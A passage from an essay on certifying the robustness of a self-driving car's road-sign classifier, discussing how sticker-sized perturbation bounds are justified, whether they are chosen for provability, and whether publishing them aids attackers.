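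If many cars report conflicts at one junction, the manufacturer should send an inspector and also use the findings to check the justification row. If inspectors begin to find two stickers on many signs, the bound is out of date, and the manufacturer has to revise it and repeat the proof.

### Are the bounds chosen because they can be proved?

A sceptic could say that the table only makes researchers' preference for convenient perturbation sets look official. A manufacturer could choose a radius of 2/255 because its verifier can handle it, then look for recordings that fit.

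The best protection is to fix the bounds and pass levels before anyone runs a verifier. An independent assessor can then check the dates and compare each bound with the raw inspection records. It must also be possible for the classifier to fail. It probably would, because the better road-sign network that Saxena and colleagues trained reached a certified accuracy of only 60.0% against a sticker of this size, and the requirement is 80%. If it did, the manufacturer could improve the network or let the car rely less on the label. It could not shrink the square to 3 by 3 pixels, because the new bound would contradict the inspectors' records.

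The writer of the requirement may still choose the shape of the set for convenience. Real stickers are round or torn, but a proof for a square covers every sticker that fits inside it. Enlarging the set is safe as long as it doesn't add images with a different true label. That needs checking here, because a 5 by 5 square might be large enough to turn a 30 sign into an 80 sign. The separate minimum for each type of sign would show such a weakness, which an overall average could hide. The car needs a second source for the speed limit where signs have this weakness.

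In the table, 10% of tampered signs fall outside the bound, and up to 20% of photographs may lack a certificate. Even if these groups don't overlap, the proof covers at least 70% of tampered signs, provided they resemble the test signs. This rough estimate is more informative than the 80% alone, and it would fall if the manufacturer chose an unrealistically small bound.

Leaving out the bound wouldn't make the guarantee broader. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, note that without a threat model, no statement about a model's robustness is possible. A proof cannot justify the bound it assumes, so the table has a separate row for the justification.

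### Do published bounds help attackers?

An attacker who reads in the table that the proof covers one sticker may use two. Cullen and colleagues raise a related concern about certificates, because an attacker who knows an image's certified radius can start searching just outside the ball of that radius. They therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

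This is a good reason to protect detailed results, but a weak one for hiding the bounds. Anyone who buys the car can put two stickers on a sign and see how the car responds. Secrecy would mostly keep the bounds from people who need them to plan fallbacks, such as road authorities and the engineers who write the driving software. The proof holds inside the bound even against an attacker who has read the whole table.

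The manufacturer can publish the bounds, the methods and the overall results while restricting the details to assessors. Those details would include the radius for each photograph, the signs without certificates and the parameters that an attacker can exploit by flipping a single bit. Mercolli and colleagues propose a similar division for medical software. They want users to receive the threat model and the robustness tests, but they don't expect companies to release all their code.

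Publishing the requirement still helps attackers, because it saves them some experiments. The manufacturer should therefore test the fallbacks against people who have read the requirement and are trying to defeat it, including by using two stickers.
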